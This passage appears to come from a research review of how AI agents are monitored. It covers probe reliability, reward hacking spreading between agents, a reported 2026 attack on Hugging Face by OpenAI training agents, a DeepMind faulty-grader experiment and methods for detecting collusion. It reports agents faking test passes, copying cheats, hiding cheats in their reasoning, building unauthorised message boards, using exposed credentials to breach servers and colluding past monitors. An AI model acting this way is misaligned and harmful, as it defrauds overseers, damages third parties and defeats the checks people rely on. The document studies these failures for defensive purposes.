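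Training directly on long prompts also worked, with 1.3% missed and 1.2% false alarms, but it made training 22 times as expensive.

### Behaviour without labels

Companies can collect or generate thousands of examples of misuse by people. Serious misconduct by an agent itself is much rarer, and researchers often have to provoke it or invent examples. Goodfire's reward-hacking probes target an agent's own behaviour, but one that researchers already knew to look for. A new way of undermining oversight would have no labelled examples to train a probe on until someone noticed it by other means. The natural language autoencoders of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues don't need labels, but running them on every token would take too much computation.

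Labels are also hard to assign for behaviour that people do anticipate. For Beam's probe, a language model divided each session into passages and answered a series of questions about the company's cyber policy. If the answers didn't settle whether a passage was harmful, it got no label. Alfano and colleagues left these passages out of both the training signal and the test, so their detection rates mostly describe the clearer cases. When the researchers read passages that the probe had flagged in harmful sessions but that were labelled harmless, many looked harmful, so some of the recorded false alarms may have been correct.

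### Unfamiliar tasks

A threshold that suits one kind of task may not suit another. Alfano and colleagues set theirs to flag 5% of harmless sessions from a mixture of sources, but the false-alarm rate varied by source. It was 2.5% on synthetic sessions, 6.9% on sessions from real use, and 19% on sessions from Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems by attacking them. The Gray Swan figure is very uncertain, but the gap between synthetic and real sessions is well supported. Detection was also worse on real sessions (92.5%) than on synthetic ones (97.8%).

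Language models handle some kinds of unfamiliar input better than probes do, as FAR.AI expected. When Kramár and colleagues had a model disguise attacks as stories, the selected probe missed 42% and Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 21%. Flash also missed about half as many multi-turn attacks as the probe. The probe did better on known jailbreak techniques, missing 2.4% compared with Flash's 8.7%. The results depend on how the input changes, so developers have to test the kinds of change that are likely in real use.

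Replaying recorded attacks is a weak test of whether a probe makes a usable alarm, because the attacker had no chance to adapt to the probe. Gray Swan's automated attacker succeeded against Beam in 8.27% of its attempts. When Alfano and colleagues replayed those attacks with the probe running, only 0.56% of attempts would have succeeded without triggering an alarm. Even without that adaptation, the probe missed at least one successful attack for 16 of the 88 harmful behaviours the attacker was pursuing.

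### Updated models

Developers often change a model after someone has trained a probe for it. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) tested what happens when the probe stays the same. Duan trained linear probes on two small open-weight models to detect harmful requests, high-stakes situations and personal information, and to tell whether requests that look unsafe really are. Duan then updated the models and ran the old probes on their new activations.

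Quantization, which stores a model's numbers less precisely to save memory, did little damage to the probes. AUROC fell by 0.05 or more in only 1.9% of 840 tests. Fine-tuning, which trains the model further for a particular purpose, had a much larger effect. Depending on the method, AUROC fell by at least 0.05 in 43–54% of tests, and in 13.75% it ended below 0.70, which Duan counted as unusable. The personal-information probes were affected most, partly because some of the fine-tuning changed how the models handled that kind of text.

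After an update, a probe's detection rate at a strict threshold could fall a lot even when its AUROC changed little. For the high-stakes probes, the median fall in AUROC over all updates was 0.014, but the median detection rate at a 1% false-alarm rate fell by almost 12 percentage points. A developer who checked only the AUROC after an update could easily miss the drop in detection.

Probes that Duan retrained on the new activations recovered about 98% of the lost performance in the median case. This suggests that the information had usually survived the update but had moved to a somewhat different direction, which the old probe no longer read correctly. A text monitor doesn't have this problem, since it reads words instead of one model's internal numbers. Probes can also weaken when training optimises a model to defeat them, which Duan's updates were not designed to do.

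A stale probe can be repaired without retraining it. Duan ran the same unlabelled prompts through the old and new versions of a model and calculated a transformation from the new activations to the old ones. He then applied the original probe to the transformed activations. This repaired all 111 stale probes he tried it on, although he counted a probe as repaired if it regained half of its lost AUROC or its AUROC rose back above 0.70. An alarm at a 1% false-alarm rate would need a stricter test, and its developer would also have to reset the threshold using harmless tasks run on the new version. The method has so far been tried only on models with two and seven billion parameters, and only after relatively light fine-tuning.

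## What changes when agents build on their own and each other's output

The alarms tested so far monitor one model doing one task, but an agent's output is rarely used only for that task. A coding agent rereads its own drafts, other agents read the code it has added to a shared project, and developers train new models on text that earlier models wrote. In each case output becomes input, and a small fault can grow each time this happens.

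| Loop | What comes back | How a small fault can grow | What an outside monitor can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent revising its work | Its own draft and the test results | The agent keeps whatever passes, including shortcuts | Every draft and every result |
| Agents sharing code and messages | Other agents' work | Each copy becomes an example for more agents | All of it, if someone collects the text from every agent |
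| Output used as training data | A model whose weights reflect earlier output | A habit enters the weights and appears in new output | The training data, but not what a model learns from it |

### One agent revising its work

As in the login repair, a coding agent edits its draft and reruns the tests until they pass. *The Coming Loop* (Ronacher, 2026) describes an outer loop in which software checks whether the agent has really finished. If it hasn't, the software sends another message or starts a fresh session, so work can continue long after the model would have stopped.

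Repetition makes rare shortcuts likely. If an agent takes a forbidden shortcut in 2% of its attempts, and the attempts are independent, the chance that it takes at least one in 50 attempts is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%. If a faulty test rejects every honest draft, the agent can pass only by cheating. *RewardHackingAgents* (Atinafu and Cohen, 2026) describes a similar weakness in agents that build machine-learning models and are judged by a single score, which they can raise by tampering with the evaluation instead of improving the model.

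Faults can also build up without any cheating. Ronacher, a software developer, finds that models respond to an error by adding a check where it occurred instead of fixing its cause. After many cycles, the code looks more robust but is harder to understand. This is one developer's experience, not a measurement, but a monitor that judged each change separately could easily miss such a problem.

Obvious cheating is easier to catch from outside. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) found that a language model reading the code was highly effective at detecting clear cases, and that extra tests hidden from the agent improved detection very little. *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?* (2026) reports that agents cheated significantly less when they had a tool for reporting faulty tests and a policy against reward hacking.

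An agent can get stuck when it receives feedback only on the finished result. Researchers showed this with an agent that writes code to build scenes in Blender, a 3D graphics program. The agent started with no functions and gradually built a library of them, while a person gave brief feedback on how the scenes looked. It rediscovered core functions comparable to a human programmer's, but its success rate on full scenes was 0%, however detailed the instructions were. To succeed, a scene needed all its objects, resting on the ground, at plausible sizes and without collisions.

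The researchers blame the feedback. Many different bugs can make a chair float, for example, so knowing that the chair floats doesn't tell the agent which bug to fix. The agent kept replacing one kind of failure with another, and made steady progress only when the researchers added a little information about the code itself. This is evidence for inspecting more than the finished result, but not for inspecting activations, because the missing information was in the code and its execution, which an input-output monitor can read.

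### A planner, a coder, a tester and a reviewer

Suppose four agents write billing software together, and one of their tests wrongly expects February 2024 to have 28 days.

1. The planner asks for a function that returns the number of days in a month, and adds that all tests must pass.
2. The coder writes a correct function and fails one test. It adds a line that returns 28 for February 2024, with the comment "match billing calendar".
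3. The tester runs the tests and reports that they all pass.
4. The reviewer reads a short change with a plausible comment and approves it, and the line enters the shared code.
5. Another coder, working on refunds, runs into a different faulty test. It looks up how the project handles dates, finds the approved line and writes a similar one. A later coder moves both exceptions into a shared table called "calendar overrides", and others add to it.

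By now the shortcut looks like a design decision. The later coders may not intend to cheat, but some customers still get the wrong bill.

The existing tests can't catch the shortcut because it is what makes them pass, but a correct test for February 2024 would. A reviewer could catch the original line by checking it against a calendar, but a reviewer who only compares a later entry with the rest of the overrides table will find it consistent. Each agent's log looks ordinary by itself, so someone would have to read the logs together to see that the shortcut spread when the refunds coder opened the first coder's file just before writing its own exception.

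Attackers can exploit that gap. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes a spying campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, in which a hacking group had Claude split the work into harmless-looking pieces and pass them to other Claude agents.

Reading the agents' activations could add the most when the first coder writes its exception. If that coder's activations represent the line as a way around a faulty test, a probe like Goodfire's might flag it despite the innocent comment. The same probe might not flag the refunds coder, which may represent its line as following the project's conventions. An investigator could use that difference to separate the agent that invented the cheat from those that copied it in good faith. But the probe could become less useful as an alarm when the shortcut spreads.

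### Why agents copy a cheat

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) measured this kind of spread in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, counting each working session as one agent. Most ran on OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna. Each agent got a programming problem with one wrong answer in its visible tests, a rule against writing code to fit the tests, and the option to stop and explain the problem. Agents in teams could also open a record of their teammates' code. The record usually labelled code "accepted" if it passed the visible tests.

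| What the agent could see | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| No teammates' work, working alone | 7% |
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| A teammate's accepted cheat | 94% |

In the first round, when the record was empty and agents had no example to follow, 33% of the agents in teams cheated. Vaid found that the cause was a single sentence telling teams that a solution would count as accepted once it passed the tests they could see. Thirty of 68 agents working alone cheated when given that sentence, compared with four of 68 team agents given an empty record without it.

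Agents might copy an accepted cheat because its acceptance looks like permission, or because the cheat shows them a method that works. Vaid tested this by changing only the record's description of the cheat. In one experiment, 96% of agents copied an accepted cheat, and 68% copied it when the record included an added line about an audit reversing the acceptance. Permission therefore explains some of the copying, but not all of it.

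In another experiment, agents copied cheats even though an AI reviewer approved only one of 172. Of the 172 agents that then saw the cheat in the record, 59 (34%) cheated as well. In the billing example, a rejected exception could still spread if it stayed where other coders could read it. Vaid proposes testing whether removing rejected cheats from the record would reduce the copying.

To test larger groups, Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent saw the unlabelled code of six neighbours, and one planted agent cheated in every round. On the first problem, the share of agents cheating rose from 11% in the first round after the cheat to 30% three rounds later. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. When planted honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test, cheating reached only 12%.

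If a warning appeared in the team chat while the cheat had no label, 20% of agents cheated, but 82% did if the warning came after the record had marked the cheat as accepted.

The spread also had limits. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Agents of the main model that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation 70% of the time, compared with 32% for those whose record had been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only written notes, the rates were 39% and 32%. The models' weights never changed, so any influence had to pass through text, which an outside monitor could read. Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments, so they measure how cheating spreads better than how often it starts.

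Vaid made one internal measurement, using a probe on a small open-weight model, Llama-3.1-8B. On the probe's scale, 0 was the average when the model worked alone and 1 was the average after it was told that cheating was allowed. The reading was 0.49 after the model saw an accepted cheat and 0.35 after it saw the same cheat without a label. This difference fits the permission explanation, but the uncertainty ranges overlap (0.36–0.61 and 0.22–0.47). The label experiments are much stronger evidence because they changed the supposed cause and measured what the agents did, using only the agents' inputs and outputs.

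### When copying grows and when it dies out

In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) studied cheats that models had learned in training. They trained small open-weight models on hard coding tasks, using a test program that a submission could trick into reporting a pass. Two of these models then supplied example code to models without this training. The researchers counted new code as cheating only if it contained a known trick, passed the weak test program and failed a stricter one.

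| Model that saw ten examples | Cheated after examples from Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | Cheated after examples from Gemma-3-12B |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 84.9% | 18.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76.5% | 14.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 17.4% | 12.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.4% | 0.0% |

The Qwen model mostly cheated with a settings file that looks like a normal part of a test setup, while the Gemma model mostly ended the test program early, which has no obvious connection to solving the task. Hu and colleagues think this difference helps explain why the Qwen model's cheat spread more.

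They also analysed mathematically when a cheat will spread through a chain of agents. A simplified calculation gives the main idea. Suppose a small fraction x of the passing submissions are cheats, and each new agent sees k of them, chosen at random. About kx of the new agents will see one cheat. Let θ be the chance that such an agent cheats too, and u the chance that an agent that sees no cheat solves the task honestly. About kxθ of the new agents then pass by cheating and about u pass honestly, so the new fraction of cheats is roughly

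kxθ / u = Rx, where R = kθ / u

Cheating spreads if R is above 1 and dies out if R is below 1. With five examples and a 10% chance of copying, R is 0.625 on easy tasks, which agents solve 80% of the time, and 2.5 on hard tasks, which they solve 20% of the time. Cheats spread more easily on hard tasks because there are fewer honest solutions to dilute them. The calculation holds only while cheats are rare, and it assumes that no agent invents a new one.

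The experiments fit this pattern. Across all tasks, honest solutions generally diluted the cheats as code passed from one agent to the next, but on hard tasks, cheating persisted in several chains after the model that introduced it had left. In the chains where Gemini 3.1 Pro copied the Gemma model's trick, cheating became more common, and agents justified it more often and more persuasively. Later reviewers would therefore see stronger arguments for the shortcut than the first reviewer did.

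Reading the cheating models' reasoning would often not have exposed the cheat, because the reasoning hid or disguised it in about 30% of cases for the two Qwen models in the study and in nearly all cases for the Llama and Gemma models. The cheat was still visible in the code. Fewer cheats got through when the coder itself or a separate agent reviewed the code, although separate reviewers sometimes rejected honest solutions.

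### When output becomes training data

A developer may train a model on text or code that another model generated, after filtering out bad examples. Anything that gets past the filter can influence the new model's weights, and that model may later help produce the next training set.

Reinforcement learning has a shorter version of this loop, because a model's own successful attempts make similar attempts more likely. OpenAI describes an agent that had to recreate a program during training without seeing the original. The agent found a way to access the original and copied it. The copy earned a reward, so the training reinforced the cheating.

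Filtering relies on bad influences being recognisable in the data. Cloud and colleagues challenged this in 2025 with an effect they called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the method. Researchers tell a "teacher" model that it loves cats and have it continue sequences of random three-digit numbers. They discard any reply that contains anything but numbers, then train a "student" model on the rest. In some cases, the student then names the cat as its favourite animal much more often than it did before.

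Someone checking this training data would see only numbers. However, Nief and colleagues found that the effect is fragile. It depends on LoRA, a cheap training method that leaves a model's original table of weights W₀ unchanged and adds a small correction:

W = W₀ + (α/r)BA

B and A are two narrow tables whose width is the rank r, and α sets the strength of the correction. For a 4,000 by 4,000 table of weights, a rank-8 correction has 64,000 adjustable numbers instead of 16 million. The preference transferred most strongly at intermediate ranks and disappeared when the researchers trained all the weights.

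It also depended on context. One student named wolves in 50.4% of its answers when its standing instructions matched those used in training, and in 12.9% when it had no instructions. The rate before training was 8.9%.

Internal experiments helped explain this. The standing instructions began by telling the model that it was Qwen. When the researchers applied the correction only at the word "Qwen", most of the effect remained, but when they applied it everywhere else, the effect nearly vanished. Nobody could have learned this by reading the numbers. But anyone who thought to ask the model about animals could easily have found the preference from outside.

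Nief and colleagues conclude from evidence in small open-weight models that traits spread unreliably this way. Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in larger OpenAI models, but those cases remain unexplained because OpenAI doesn't disclose the methods of the training service they used.

A cheat that enters training could also lead to other kinds of misbehaviour. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* summarises an Anthropic experiment in which models that learned to cheat on real coding tasks went on to sabotage work and cooperate with malicious users. The post itself describes a setting where reward hacking didn't lead to such severe misbehaviour, so whether it does seems to depend on how the model was trained.

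### The Hugging Face incident

All three loops contributed to the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI traces the attack back to a training run on May 12, when an agent needed a file it couldn't reach. The agent left a note in Artifactory, a store of software packages that many agents shared, asking others to upload the file. By the next day, other agents were finding notes like this and adding their own.

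OpenAI later found that training had reinforced the use of improvised channels like this one. In one training run that contributed to the model behind most of the attack, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed about the same, but serious cases, such as agents sharing data they weren't supposed to, rose sharply. Cheating also increased. When OpenAI replaced the Artifactory system on July 6, the old messages disappeared, but the model kept what it had learned, and its agents built a new message board within three days.

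They were working on ExploitGym, a test in which an agent must use a particular software flaw to obtain a secret code. Some of the tasks appear to be impossible. In OpenAI's tests, 198 of the 898 tasks (22%) have never been solved by any model, and these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board.

In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), Wijk and Cotra of METR and Greenblatt of Redwood Research reconstruct what happened next. On the evening of July 8, an agent with an impossible task posted a request for ideas. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. About 1,200 agents eventually sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack. Roughly 95% of the agents ran on an internal research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol.

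The agents soon worked out how to produce the secret codes without solving the tasks, but they believed that an automatic scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify them. Wijk and colleagues understand that OpenAI used no such scorer, so the agents could have got a perfect score by submitting the codes. The agents passed this false belief to one another, and it drove most of their later work, including the attack.

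That work had a clear division of labour. One agent with a large budget took over the notes of the agent that had started the board, and sent about a tenth of all assignments while it was active. Nine of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work that traced back to it. Some groups tried to learn how the scorer worked, while others tried to falsify their records or replace the software they were supposed to attack. Recruiters persuaded agents that had nearly used up their budgets to run experiments that would probably ruin those agents' own tasks. Agents also claimed ownership of shared files and could veto each other's plans, although one agent gave the others only about 40 seconds to object.

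The agents turned to Hugging Face hoping to find information about the scorer. On July 10, one agent found working login credentials exposed on the internet and posted them to the board. The next day the same agent got a Hugging Face server to reveal private data, and hundreds of others switched to the attack. More than 90% of the 533 agents active on the board in that period took part. OpenAI reports that the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines and downloaded four private code repositories.

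Many of the agents stopped at the same moment early on July 12, probably because an outside process ended them. Hugging Face locked out the rest on July 13. On July 19, agents running a different model found some of the earlier agents' output still in Artifactory and used it to regain administrator access to that system.

One agent that knew the attack was outside its task reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." As in Vaid's experiments, an agent could know the rule and still follow the group. Objections occasionally worked, as when one agent vetoed a plan to email a researcher for access to data and the other complied. A scan of the transcripts found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none did.

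Other agents have improvised a similar channel. *Import AI 472* (Clark, 2026) reports that agents working on a web-search task wrote about 18,000 posts on a German message board. The agents identified themselves as OpenAI's.

### The evidence investigators had

The investigators estimate that their roughly 1,300 transcripts cover a little over 90% of what the agents did on the message board. They found alterations in about 7% of the transcripts. All were obvious, small-scale tests, but the investigators couldn't rule out having missed subtler ones. OpenAI says that no alteration it observed reached the logs its graders and monitors read. That is hard to reconcile with the investigators' findings, unless those logs differed from the transcripts the investigators received.

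The outside investigators could not query the main model, and OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't either. OpenAI had stopped running it on July 25, four days before agreeing to the investigation. The investigators therefore couldn't replay a decision with altered messages, which the UK AI Security Institute did with Mythos 5.

The transcripts were also far too long for people to read, often millions of tokens each. The investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse them, although some of the attacking agents had run on the same model. Its analyses contained errors and often adopted the viewpoint of the agent being analysed. Wijk and colleagues found no sign that it lied to them, but doubt they would have noticed if it had.

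Their account of the agents' motives has the same weakness. The analysis agents classified 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour and found that 97 had written about wanting access to the scorer or information about it, and 21 about helping other agents or the group. Nobody had time to check these labels carefully, and the agents may have left other influences out of their reasoning.

### A hundred agents and a faulty grader

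In a Google DeepMind experiment by Paglieri and colleagues (2026), some agents did resist. According to The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*, the researchers asked 100 agents running Gemini 3.1 Pro to prove 71 mathematical conjectures. The agents had a public board, private messages and a shared library that automatically stored every proof the grader accepted. Their instructions warned that the grader would detect and reject any cheating.

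The agents solved 37 problems honestly in the first hour. Then one of them found that it could make a conjecture trivially true by redefining its symbols, and the grader accepted the result. Other agents studied the fake proofs in the library and copied the method. Within about half an hour, the group had faked proofs for the other 34 problems.

Only 14% of the agents cheated; 9% dismissed the rules outright, and 5% refused at first but changed their minds. One of the 5% wrote that the warning "now appears to be a bluff", because others had cheated without consequences. The rules also rewarded speed, since each problem went permanently to whoever submitted first. Most agents (62%) never noticed the cheating, and the remaining 24% opposed it by checking proofs, warning others or complaining to the organisers.

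Nobody read those complaints until the run was over. The agents that objected had found the cheating by reading the shared library, which was also how the exploit spread. Cutting off communication would have slowed the copying but made the cheating harder for other agents to find.

The complaints also suggest one reason why the Hugging Face agents alerted nobody. The DeepMind agents believed they could contact the organisers, while some of the agents in the OpenAI incident wrote that they had no user to notify or no way to report outside. Other differences between the models and tasks could also explain the contrast.

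### Whether inspection was what was missing

Both incidents mainly show a lack of outside monitoring and of people acting on what it finds. In the DeepMind case, a check for redefined symbols would have exposed the fake proofs, and someone reading the complaints during the run would have learned about the proofs then. In the OpenAI case, the agents wrote openly about their plans, and the company believes its current reasoning monitor would have caught them in time.

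More information alone might not have been enough. Around May 26, an OpenAI team had seen agents using a message board and reaching the internet, and the responders to the June 27 alert knew that agents were using Artifactory as a message board. OpenAI says that the leaders responsible for incident response didn't see the significance of this. An alarm from a probe could also have failed to prompt action unless someone had the duty to stop the run.

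Molinari and Bettineschi describe both incidents as collusion over unmonitored channels and propose detecting such cases by comparing agents' activations. This comparison would help most when agents hide their coordination in harmless-looking messages, which the agents in these incidents mostly didn't do.

The case for inspection is stronger when investigators want to know why the agents acted or what a model absorbed in training. The Decoder reports that METR wants investigators of such incidents to be able to run every model involved, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. For deeper investigations, METR suggests removing parts of the training data to see what changes. With the weights of the Hugging Face model, investigators could also suppress an agent's representation of what its peers were doing and test whether it would still have joined the attack. OpenAI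 could still allow such a test, since it has moved the model's weights to restricted storage.

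## What can be read across a group of agents

The agents that attacked Hugging Face mostly wrote openly about what they were doing, so their messages could have exposed the plan. Agents that coordinate in secret are harder to catch. Suppose a coder agent plants a security flaw and a reviewer agent helps by commenting only on variable names. The code may look competent and the review merely shallow. The evidence of collusion may be something these two agents share but their teammates don't.

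An overseer doesn't know in advance which agents to compare. Four agents can form 11 groups of two or more, 10 can form 1,013, and 20 can form more than a million. Testing each group separately would also add another chance of a false alarm with every test.

*Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (Rose, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2026) treats detecting collusion as a statistical problem. Its working definition counts agents as colluding if they have communicated, directly or through others, and all take a harmful action. The definition doesn't require proof that the communication caused the action, because that would mean rerunning events without the messages.

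### Combining scores from several agents

The HELIOS framework applies a probe to each agent and combines the scores into one number for the group. One such number, Peak Suspicion, is the highest score. Another, Deception Split, is the average of the two highest scores minus the average of the two lowest in a team of four.

Deception Split assumes that exactly two agents collude. A scan statistic drops this assumption by trying every group C and comparing its average score with that of the other agents:

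S(C) = (average of C − average of the others) / √(1/|C| + 1/|others|)

Here |C| is the number of agents in the group, and the result is the highest S(C) found. The best group of any size consists of the top-scoring agents, so with 20 agents a computer has to check only 19 groups. The scores below are invented.

| Situation | Agents' scores | Peak Suspicion | Deception Split | Scan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
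| Two agents collude | 3.0, 2.8, 0.2, 0.0 | 3.0 | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| Three agents collude | 3.0, 2.9, 2.8, 0.1 | 3.0 | 1.5 | 2.4 |
| One honest agent has an odd score | 3.0, 0.2, 0.1, 0.1 | 3.0 | 1.5 | 2.5 |

Peak Suspicion can't distinguish the three cases. Deception Split works well for two colluders but scores three no higher than the false alarm. The scan finds the right group in both collusion cases, but it also gives the odd honest agent a high score.

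The best choice also depends on how often the signal appears. Suppose an honest agent's scores over 100 messages average 0 with a standard deviation of 1. If a colluder scores 6 on one message and normally on the rest, its highest score stands out, because an honest agent's highest is usually about 2.5. Its average rises by only 0.06, less than the average's standard deviation of 0.1. If every score is instead 0.4 higher than normal, the average is four standard deviations too high, but the highest score is typically about 2.9, which roughly one honest agent in six also reaches.

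If an overseer knew exactly how scores are distributed with and without collusion, the best test would be the ratio of the scores' probability under collusion to their probability under honesty. But this ratio is different for each possible group and signal strength. Rose and colleagues know of no test that is best for all of them, and think none is likely to exist.

### The NARCBench tests

Rose and colleagues built a benchmark, NARCBench, to compare these methods. In its committee tasks, four agents debate a choice and vote, for example on which of two patients should get a liver transplant. In the collusion runs, two of the agents have secret instructions to push the worse option, and they plan this in a private channel that the monitor can't read. The researchers trained probes on 36 runs in which both colluders had followed through.

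They then applied the probes, without further training, to two other sets of tasks. One covers six kinds of work, including code review and a software build pipeline. The other is a card game in which one player secretly passes information to a partner through casual conversation. The table also includes Activation Alignment, which measures the average similarity of full activations across all pairs of agents, without using the probe scores.

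| AUROC on work tasks / card game | Peak Suspicion | Deception Split | Activation Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 0.84 / 1.00 | 0.88 / 0.99 | 0.48 / 1.00 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.90 / 1.00 | 0.92 / 0.99 | 0.73 / 1.00 |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 0.84 / 0.98 | 0.69 / 0.87 | 0.58 / 0.76 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.56 / 0.74 | 0.65 / 0.40 | 0.72 / 0.99 |

No method was best in every case. On GPT-OSS-20B, Activation Alignment ranked the card games almost perfectly, while Deception Split did worse than guessing. A company would need to know which method suits its agents before any collusion happens.

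Alarms on work tasks also performed much worse than the AUROC suggests. With a 1% limit on false alarms, the best method on Llama caught 38% of the collusion runs. That figure is rough because the test had only a few dozen honest runs, so a single false alarm would have exceeded the limit. Collusion was even harder to detect in larger teams. When two of eight Qwen agents colluded on work tasks, the best AUROC was 0.64.

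The software tasks also show that ordinary review can often catch the flaws that colluding agents introduce. In code review, the colluding submitter planted a security flaw and an accomplice raised only cosmetic points, but the honest reviewers almost always found the flaw. In the build pipeline, the code writer and the test writer colluded so that the tests avoided the flawed code. The honest reviewer and deployer still caught the flaw in about two-thirds of runs.

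Text monitors did poorly on the card game. Qwen3-32B flagged one of the 20 collusion games and none of the 20 honest ones, while Claude Sonnet 5 flagged all 40. When Claude was given an explanation of the threat and examples from similar games, it classified all 40 correctly. With examples from the committee tasks instead, which the probes were also trained on, it caught 11 of the 20 collusion games and had no false alarms.

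These monitors read only the public conversation. A company that runs its own agents can also read their instructions and private messages, where the collusion in NARCBench is explicit.

### Detecting the instruction or the decision

All of NARCBench's colluders were told to collude, and none of its honest agents were. A probe could therefore score well by detecting the instruction, whether or not the agent followed it. Mohsin and Rahman (2026) tested this in *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* by adding agents that received the same instruction and refused. Most of their experiments used Qwen3-14B on NARCBench's committee scenarios.

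| Separating agents that joined from agents that refused | AUROC |
|---|---|
| NARCBench's training method | 0.46 |
| Probe that also trained on refusers, instruction present | 1.00 |
| The same probe, instruction removed from the input | 0.61 |
| Probe trained on agents' free choices, instruction removed | 0.73 |

NARCBench's method could not tell colluders from refusers. The improved probe's apparent success at this could have come from detecting a sentence in the refusers' input that said they had declined. Its performance fell sharply when the researchers removed the instruction and the private messages. The unfamiliar input may explain part of the drop, and the drop was smaller in a code-review task and on two other models, where the AUROC was 0.75 to 0.80.

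In the experiment in the last row, Mohsin and Rahman gave every agent the same prompt and let it decide whether to join. A probe trained on those choices can't rely on differences in the instructions, so its score of 0.73 is better evidence that activations contain information about the decision. But as an alarm, the best version of the probe caught only 45% of attempts at a 1% false-alarm rate. It gave the most false alarms on agents that were coordinating honestly, and more examples of joiners didn't help.

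Timing also matters. NARCBench scores its committee runs after the vote, when a rule that only checks whether agents voted for the colluders' option has an AUROC of 0.990. The same rule detects nothing before the vote.

Comparisons with text monitors can mislead for a similar reason. In 57% of the attempts, no colluder argued publicly for the target option before the vote, so monitors limited to the public record had little to detect. The best monitor of the agents' public positions caught 5% of attempts at a 1% false-alarm rate, compared with 86% for the improved probe. But a simple word-count classifier caught 49% when given the agents' instructions and private messages. Much of the probe's advantage therefore came from indirect access to text that the public-record monitors didn't have.

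Detecting an instruction is still useful when an overseer can't see it, for instance because an attacker planted it. A collusive goal could also exist only in the weights. Mohsin and Rahman trained agents on colluders' replies with the instructions removed, and the improved probe distinguished them from agents trained on honest replies with an AUROC of 0.995. At its existing threshold, the probe flagged every run with a collusive goal, but also 21% of the runs with agents trained on honest replies. It may have detected traces of the colluders' writing style rather than a goal.

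### Collusion that nobody instructed

Nobody told the OpenAI or Google DeepMind agents to work together against the rules, so detectors trained on instructed collusion may not catch such cases. Rose and colleagues tested their probes in a setting from Shi and colleagues, in which two agents review each other's work over ten rounds. A bug limits message length, so neither agent can send enough for the other to check the work properly, but some agents approve it anyway.

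At least one agent colluded in 229 of the 480 rounds. Claude Sonnet 5 read the agents' justifications and later reflections and found that they stated collusive reasoning in only two of those 229 rounds. Three of the five detection methods, including Peak Suspicion and Deception Split, did no better than guessing. Activation Alignment had an AUROC of 0.64, and the best method, a classifier that uses all the agents' activations together, reached 0.73.

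Rose and colleagues can't tell whether these agents deliberately covered for each other or just judged the work badly. If they judged it badly, there may have been no shared plan for a probe to find.

Mohsin and Rahman also tested their probe on episodes that Shi and colleagues released. It had an AUROC of 0.50, while a word-count classifier reached 0.89 because the agents in those episodes colluded openly in their messages. This needn't conflict with the finding of Rose and colleagues, who looked for stated reasons in the agents' justifications and reflections. Together, the two findings suggest that a monitor should read all of a team's messages as well as each agent's explanation of its verdict.

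A second test imitated the Hugging Face incident: one agent had asked for help on a shared board. In 1,152 runs of four agents, only four agents posted a solution. The methods had AUROCs from 0.55 to 0.74, but four cases are far too few to rank them.

### Comparing what agents share

Molinari and Bettineschi propose a method, Jacobian Pair Contrast (J-PACT), that needs no examples of collusion. It uses the Jacobian lens to break each agent's activation into a small set of words, each assigned a fraction of the total. It then looks for words that two agents share more with each other than with the rest of the team.

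For one word, let zᵢ be its share in agent i's activation. The overlap between agents i and j is

gᵢⱼ = √(zᵢ zⱼ)

In a team of N agents, the pair contrast is

rᵢⱼ = [gᵢⱼ − (1 / (2(N − 2))) Σ (gᵢₖ + gⱼₖ)]₊

The sum runs over every agent k outside the pair, and the plus sign turns negative results into 0. Suppose the word "mislead" has a share of 0.16 in agent A, 0.09 in B, and 0.01 in both C and D. The overlap between A and B is √(0.16 × 0.09), or 0.12. A overlaps with C and D by 0.04 each, and B overlaps with them by 0.03 each, for an average of 0.035. The contrast for A and B is 0.12 − 0.035, or 0.085. A word such as "vote" with a share of 0.09 in all four agents would have a contrast of 0, because every pair would have the same overlap.

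J-PACT averages the contrast over layers, turns and the words that the pair has shared in this way. The team's score is that of its highest-scoring pair. With four agents, the method can split the team into two pairs but can't tell which pair is colluding, because the two honest agents may also share words that the colluders lack, for instance about judging fairly. The split was right in 99% of the committee runs that the method flagged, compared with 33% by chance.

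To see what colluders share, Molinari and Bettineschi compared 100 colluding DeepSeek-V4-Flash agents with the same agents given honest instructions in the same situations. Just before replying, 86 of the colluders had a word for misrepresentation, concealment or remorse in their readout, as did 33 of their honest counterparts. Words for remorse, such as "regret", appeared in the readouts of 51 colluders and three counterparts. In 35 of 50 collusion runs, the colluding pair shared such a word that neither honest agent had. In four of 50 honest runs, some pair of agents shared such a word that the other agents lacked.

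These differences are probably somewhat inflated, because the researchers chose the words from a set that was unusually common in the colluders' readouts. The colluders' instructions also mentioned deception, so the words might reflect what the agents had read.

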